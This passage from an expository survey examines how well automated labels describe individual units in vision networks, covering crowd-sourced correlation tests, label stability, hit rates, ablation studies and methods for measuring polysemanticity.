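Correlation did best in a further test on units whose concept is known. It compares a unit's activation with the presence of the concept over all images, including those with weak responses. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used it to rate labels from five methods for 100 random units in the last block of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. Crowd workers marked which images contained the labelled concept. Marking every image would have cost about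 $600 for each pair of unit and label, so the researchers picked 90 images per pair, favouring the most informative, and corrected for the uneven selection.

| Method | Average AUC with generated pictures (600 units) | Average correlation with crowd labels (200 units) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | not tested | 0.12 |
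| Linear Explanations, one concept | not tested | 0.19 |
| LINE | 0.95 | not tested |

MAIA is a language model that runs experiments on a unit, such as editing images. Linear Explanations performed best, probably because it is the only method that fits its labels to the whole range of activations rather than just the highest ones.

The columns differ greatly. A correlation of 0.16 means that the label accounts for less than 3% of the variation in a unit's activation. The low correlation is partly unavoidable, because a concept that is either present or absent can't track a graded response, and crowd workers gave the wrong answer 13% of the time in a pilot test. But the result is consistent with the other tests, in which a label can describe a unit's top images well and most of its behaviour poorly.

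When a model related to CLIP replaced the crowd workers in the same comparison, Network Dissection scored 0.12 on the ResNet-50 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.19. The researchers suspect that Broden's lack of words for animal species lowered Network Dissection's score. These correlations depend heavily on the set-up, so rankings within one study are more informative than the values themselves. For almost the same layer and nominally the same measure, Zaigrajew and colleagues report about 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect.

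### How often the label changes

CLIP-Dissect's labels also depend on which images happen to be in the probe dataset. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* measures this by drawing a new dataset from the original one at random, with some images repeated and others left out, and labelling the units again. After 100 rounds, the researchers counted how often each unit received its most common label:

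| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

On the ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect gave a unit a different label from its usual one in a third of the rounds. Network Dissection was more stable on that network, perhaps because it uses the position of the activations, but it was far less stable than CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt. Some of the changes may be harmless swaps between related words. For one ResNet-50 unit, CLIP-Dissect's label changed from "merchandising" to "slogan" to "signage" as the number of probe images grew from 100 to 10,000, and it did not change again with 50,000.

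## Does a matched unit respond only to its concept?

Readers often treat the matched share as a count of single-meaning units, and the rest of the layer as polysemantic. This assumes both that a matched unit responds only to its concept and that an unmatched unit responds to several unrelated things. Let *s* be the matched share, *a* the fraction of matched units that are polysemantic, and *b* the fraction of unmatched units that are. The polysemantic share of the whole layer is then

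$$s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

Subtracting the matched share from 100% means setting *a* to 0% and *b* to 100%. Among the 37 units that Mu and Andreas scored and judged, *a* was 29% and *b* was 46%.

Subtracting the matched share from 100% happens to give the right polysemantic share for this sample, because 13 units are unmatched and 13 are polysemantic. But only six units are in both groups, and the errors cancel only because the matched share is 65%. With the same *a* and *b* and the 38.7% matched share of the Places205 AlexNet, 40% of units would be polysemantic, while subtraction would give 61%. The 40% is not an estimate for AlexNet, because the sample is too small and comes from too different a network.

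### One filter, several concepts

Network Dissection records only the label that best matches a unit, but even the best-matching units can respond to other things. Zhou and colleagues show the two units in each of five networks that best match certain objects. One of the GoogLeNet units responds to both horses and dogs, and another responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. Zhou and colleagues describe such units as responding to generalizations of a concept. Whether these units count as polysemantic depends on how broad a single concept may be.

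*Net2Vec*, by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, examines whether a single filter fully encodes a concept without help from other filters, and whether it encodes only that concept. They mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 682 Broden concepts with suitable pixel labels.

To test whether one filter is enough, they chose the filter with the highest IoU for each concept on one set of images and scored it on another. They compared it with a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer:

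$$M(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right)$$

Here $A_k$ is the activation of filter *k* at a given position, and $T_k$ is its usual top-0.5% threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights $w_k$ separately for each concept, and the function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Pixels where this number exceeds one half form the predicted region.

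A weighted combination of filters matched or beat the best single filter for 91.6% of concepts in conv1 and 75.7% in conv5. Most exceptions were concepts with few training images or very small objects, which made the weights hard to learn. In conv5, performance peaked with about 8 filters for parts and materials and about 16 for objects. The average improvement over single filters was two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in self-supervised ones.

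A single filter rarely encodes a concept fully, but it might still respond only to that concept. For example, a filter that responds only to dogs' ears would miss most of each dog without responding to anything other than dogs.

The evidence on whether a filter responds to only one concept is weaker. Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each filter was the best match for. About 15% of conv1 filters were the best match for at least 20 concepts, while many filters in the other layers were the best match for none. But conv5 has only 256 filters for 682 concepts, so each filter must be the best match for 2.7 concepts on average. This would be true even if every filter responded to only one thing, because a filter can be the best match for a concept it barely overlaps.

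A filter that matches several concepts can also have a single meaning. Filter 66 in conv5 matches sheep, horses and cows, and *Net2Vec* describes it as apparently selective for the torsos of farm animals. Treating the three labels as separate concepts would make the filter look polysemantic.

### Hit rates and false alarms

If a unit detects buses, most buses should activate it strongly and most other things should not. In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested this for 49 units that Network Dissection labels "bus". They used 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, three of which are kinds of bus, and counted the buses among the 100 images that activated each unit most. A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average.

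| Network | "Bus" units | IoU | Buses in the top 100: lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Places365) | 7 | 0.04–0.15 | 8 | 19 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet (Places365) | 17 | 0.04–0.17 | 0 | 6 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 25 | 0.04–0.11 | 0 | 5 | 58 |

All 49 units responded more strongly on average to buses than to other images, so the labels aren't arbitrary. But only three had a majority of buses in their top 100 images, and 26 had fewer than ten. Even the GoogLeNet unit with the highest IoU for "bus" among those trained on ImageNet had no buses in its top 100, although its average activation was three times as high for buses as for other images.

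These results show that the units are not selective for buses, but they don't show that the units have several unrelated meanings. The top 100 images for a unit that responds to any large vehicle with a row of windows could all be of trams and train carriages. ImageNet also gives each photograph a single class, so a picture of a traffic light with a bus behind it would count as a false alarm.

Gale and colleagues also examined about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit in a fully connected layer looks like an excellent detector for monarch butterflies when judged only by the 60 images that activate it most, 59 of which show monarchs. Only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the set activate it that strongly, and 72 don't activate it at all.

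Lowering the threshold puts more butterflies above it, but also more other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest *informedness*, which is the share of butterflies above it minus the share of other images above it. The best unit in the network reached 0.91, also for monarchs. They report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not monarchs, although their counts imply at most about 98%.

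That percentage mostly reflects how rare monarchs are. A unit that responded to 95% of monarchs and only 4% of other images would also have an informedness of 0.91. Other images outnumber monarchs by 580 to 1, so they would still make up 96% of the images above the threshold.

The same arithmetic helps reconcile these results with a much more favourable one. Bau and colleagues tested a VGG-16 unit that matches "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. With a simple threshold, the unit distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes at a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it, so 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. The butterfly unit with 59 monarchs in its top 60 has an informedness of 0.82, or a balanced accuracy of 91%. By this measure, the unit that Gale and colleagues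 reject as a detector outperforms the one that Bau and colleagues present as a success.

Both groups therefore found units that respond to a concept much more than to other things, but far from exclusively. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is a matter of terminology. For polysemanticity, what the false alarms are matters more, and counting them doesn't show this. A unit may have one broad meaning if its false alarms all resemble butterflies, but it has several if they include unrelated things.

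A matched unit can also respond to things outside its concept. CLIP-Dissect's labels fit well for the 0.1% of images that activate a unit most strongly, but much less well for the top 1% and 5%. In Network Dissection, a unit can pass the low cutoff of 0.04 with most of its mask outside the concept.

### What happens when researchers remove a unit

People often reply that matched units must be meaningful because the network relies on them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, tested this reliance by setting a unit's weights to zero and measuring accuracy again. Removing a bed unit from an AlexNet trained on Places365 lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

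More than half of the units in conv5 each caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. With 365 classes, the largest change will often be sizeable by chance, so the researchers also removed random directions from the layer, using the same kind of rotation as Network Dissection. Removing these directions caused smaller drops in the worst-affected classes than removing single units did.

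A unit's concept scores also helped predict which class its removal would harm most. A simple classifier trained on three copies of the network predicted the right class for 38.7% of units in two other copies, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. The classifier used each unit's scores for all the Broden concepts, so this result doesn't show that the best label alone is enough to predict the class.

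Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
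| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for one class match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

These experiments are good evidence that the network uses the units and that many labels describe something relevant to its answers, but they don't show that the units respond only to the concepts in their labels. Setting a unit to zero removes all of its responses at once, so removing the snow unit would make ski resorts harder to recognize even if the unit also responded to white bed linen.

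The classes damaged by removing a unit can hint at its other meanings, but they have to be interpreted carefully. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mainly affected ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These objects are unrelated, but all of them can carry lettering on a plain surface, so the unit may still have a single meaning.

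Bau and colleagues also found that units with a high IoU tend to be important for many classes. This could be because a concept such as "tree" is useful for recognizing many scenes, or because the unit has several meanings that are useful for different scenes. Some unmatched units are probably important too. For over half the units in AlexNet's conv5, removing the unit lowers accuracy on some class by more than 10 points, and Network Dissection matches a smaller share of the layer's units in the Places205 version.

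### Are unmatched units polysemantic?

A unit with one clear meaning can go unmatched because Broden has no label for its concept, or because the concept covers too much or too little of the images to reach an IoU of 0.04. A network may also divide one concept among several units, each covering only part of it.

Splitting a concept among several units is less likely than it may seem to be the only reason they miss the cutoff. If each unit's mask lies entirely on the concept, the concept has to be spread over more than 25 units before they all fall below the cutoff. But if the units also respond to other things, their precision may be too low to reach it, and they may be polysemantic.

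In a crowdsourced check by Zhou and colleagues, people found 194 of AlexNet's 256 conv5 units interpretable, which gives a rough idea of how many unmatched units have a recognizable meaning. If the network these people rated also has 99 detectors, then at least 95 of its 157 unmatched units, or about 60%, are interpretable. This is a minimum because it assumes that all 99 detectors are among the 194 interpretable units.

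The same check casts doubt on some labels, especially those for textures. In conv5, an average of 75% of raters accepted Network Dissection's labels for object units, but only 39% accepted those for texture units.

However, people's judgements depend on the pictures they see. These raters saw real photographs and judged 45% of conv5 units to respond to objects. Gale and colleagues instead showed volunteers computer-generated images designed to activate each unit as strongly as possible, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of conv5 units. Gale and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet rather than Places, and their question excluded colours and textures, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a tenfold gap. The 60% could therefore be much lower with a stricter test.

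### Giving a unit several descriptions

Researchers could measure polysemanticity more directly by counting how many descriptions each unit needs. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 give units more than one description, but none appears to have produced a figure for the share of vision units that need more than one. The closest figures are still the human judgements of 31% for the strongest activations and 85% for the whole range.

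Most of these methods group the inputs that strongly activate a unit and describe each group separately. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses CLIP to do this for vision networks. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies the idea to language models. For each unit, it sorts 1,000 strongly activating pieces of text into five groups, and a language model describes each group. The average similarity of the five descriptions measures how closely related the unit's meanings are. Earlier work had labelled one unit in the language model GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but it turned out to respond to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

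Fixing the number of groups in advance makes it hard to count a unit's meanings. PRISM gives even a monosemantic unit five descriptions, and a polysemanticity measure in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* always uses two groups. Both use a graded score to measure how different the groups are, so calculating the share of units with more than one meaning would require another cutoff.

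Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, took the 50 image patches that most activate each unit in the last two groups of layers of a ResNet-50 and divided each unit's patches into two to five clusters. Their index is high if the clusters are clearly separate and also differ in their ImageNet classes and in the words that CLIP gives them. For most high-scoring units in the last group of layers, the patches split best into two or three clusters. But a single cluster was never an option, so this doesn't show that most units have several meanings.

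The index also has technical problems. Gupta and Kumar randomly rotated the points that represent the patches to find out how much grouping would occur by chance. A rotation leaves all the distances between points unchanged, so it can't break up groups and doesn't provide a chance level. The ranking of units is also unstable, since using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated only 0.42 with the original.

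*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) groups a unit's strongest activations by how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to them, on the assumption that different concepts reach the unit through different inputs. The algorithm sets the number of groups automatically. The unit's incoming weights are then divided among several subunits, one for each group. The subunits' outputs add up exactly to the original activation, so the network's answers stay the same.

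One study tested how well a single concept could predict a unit's activations on new images, including weak activations. For the original units in the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was only 0.10. For the subunits created by splitting those units, it was 0.34. One concept therefore predicts very little of what a typical unit in this layer does, and splitting the unit improves the prediction considerably. The improvement doesn't show how many units had unrelated meanings, because the same procedure could also divide a unit for animals into one subunit for dogs and another for birds.
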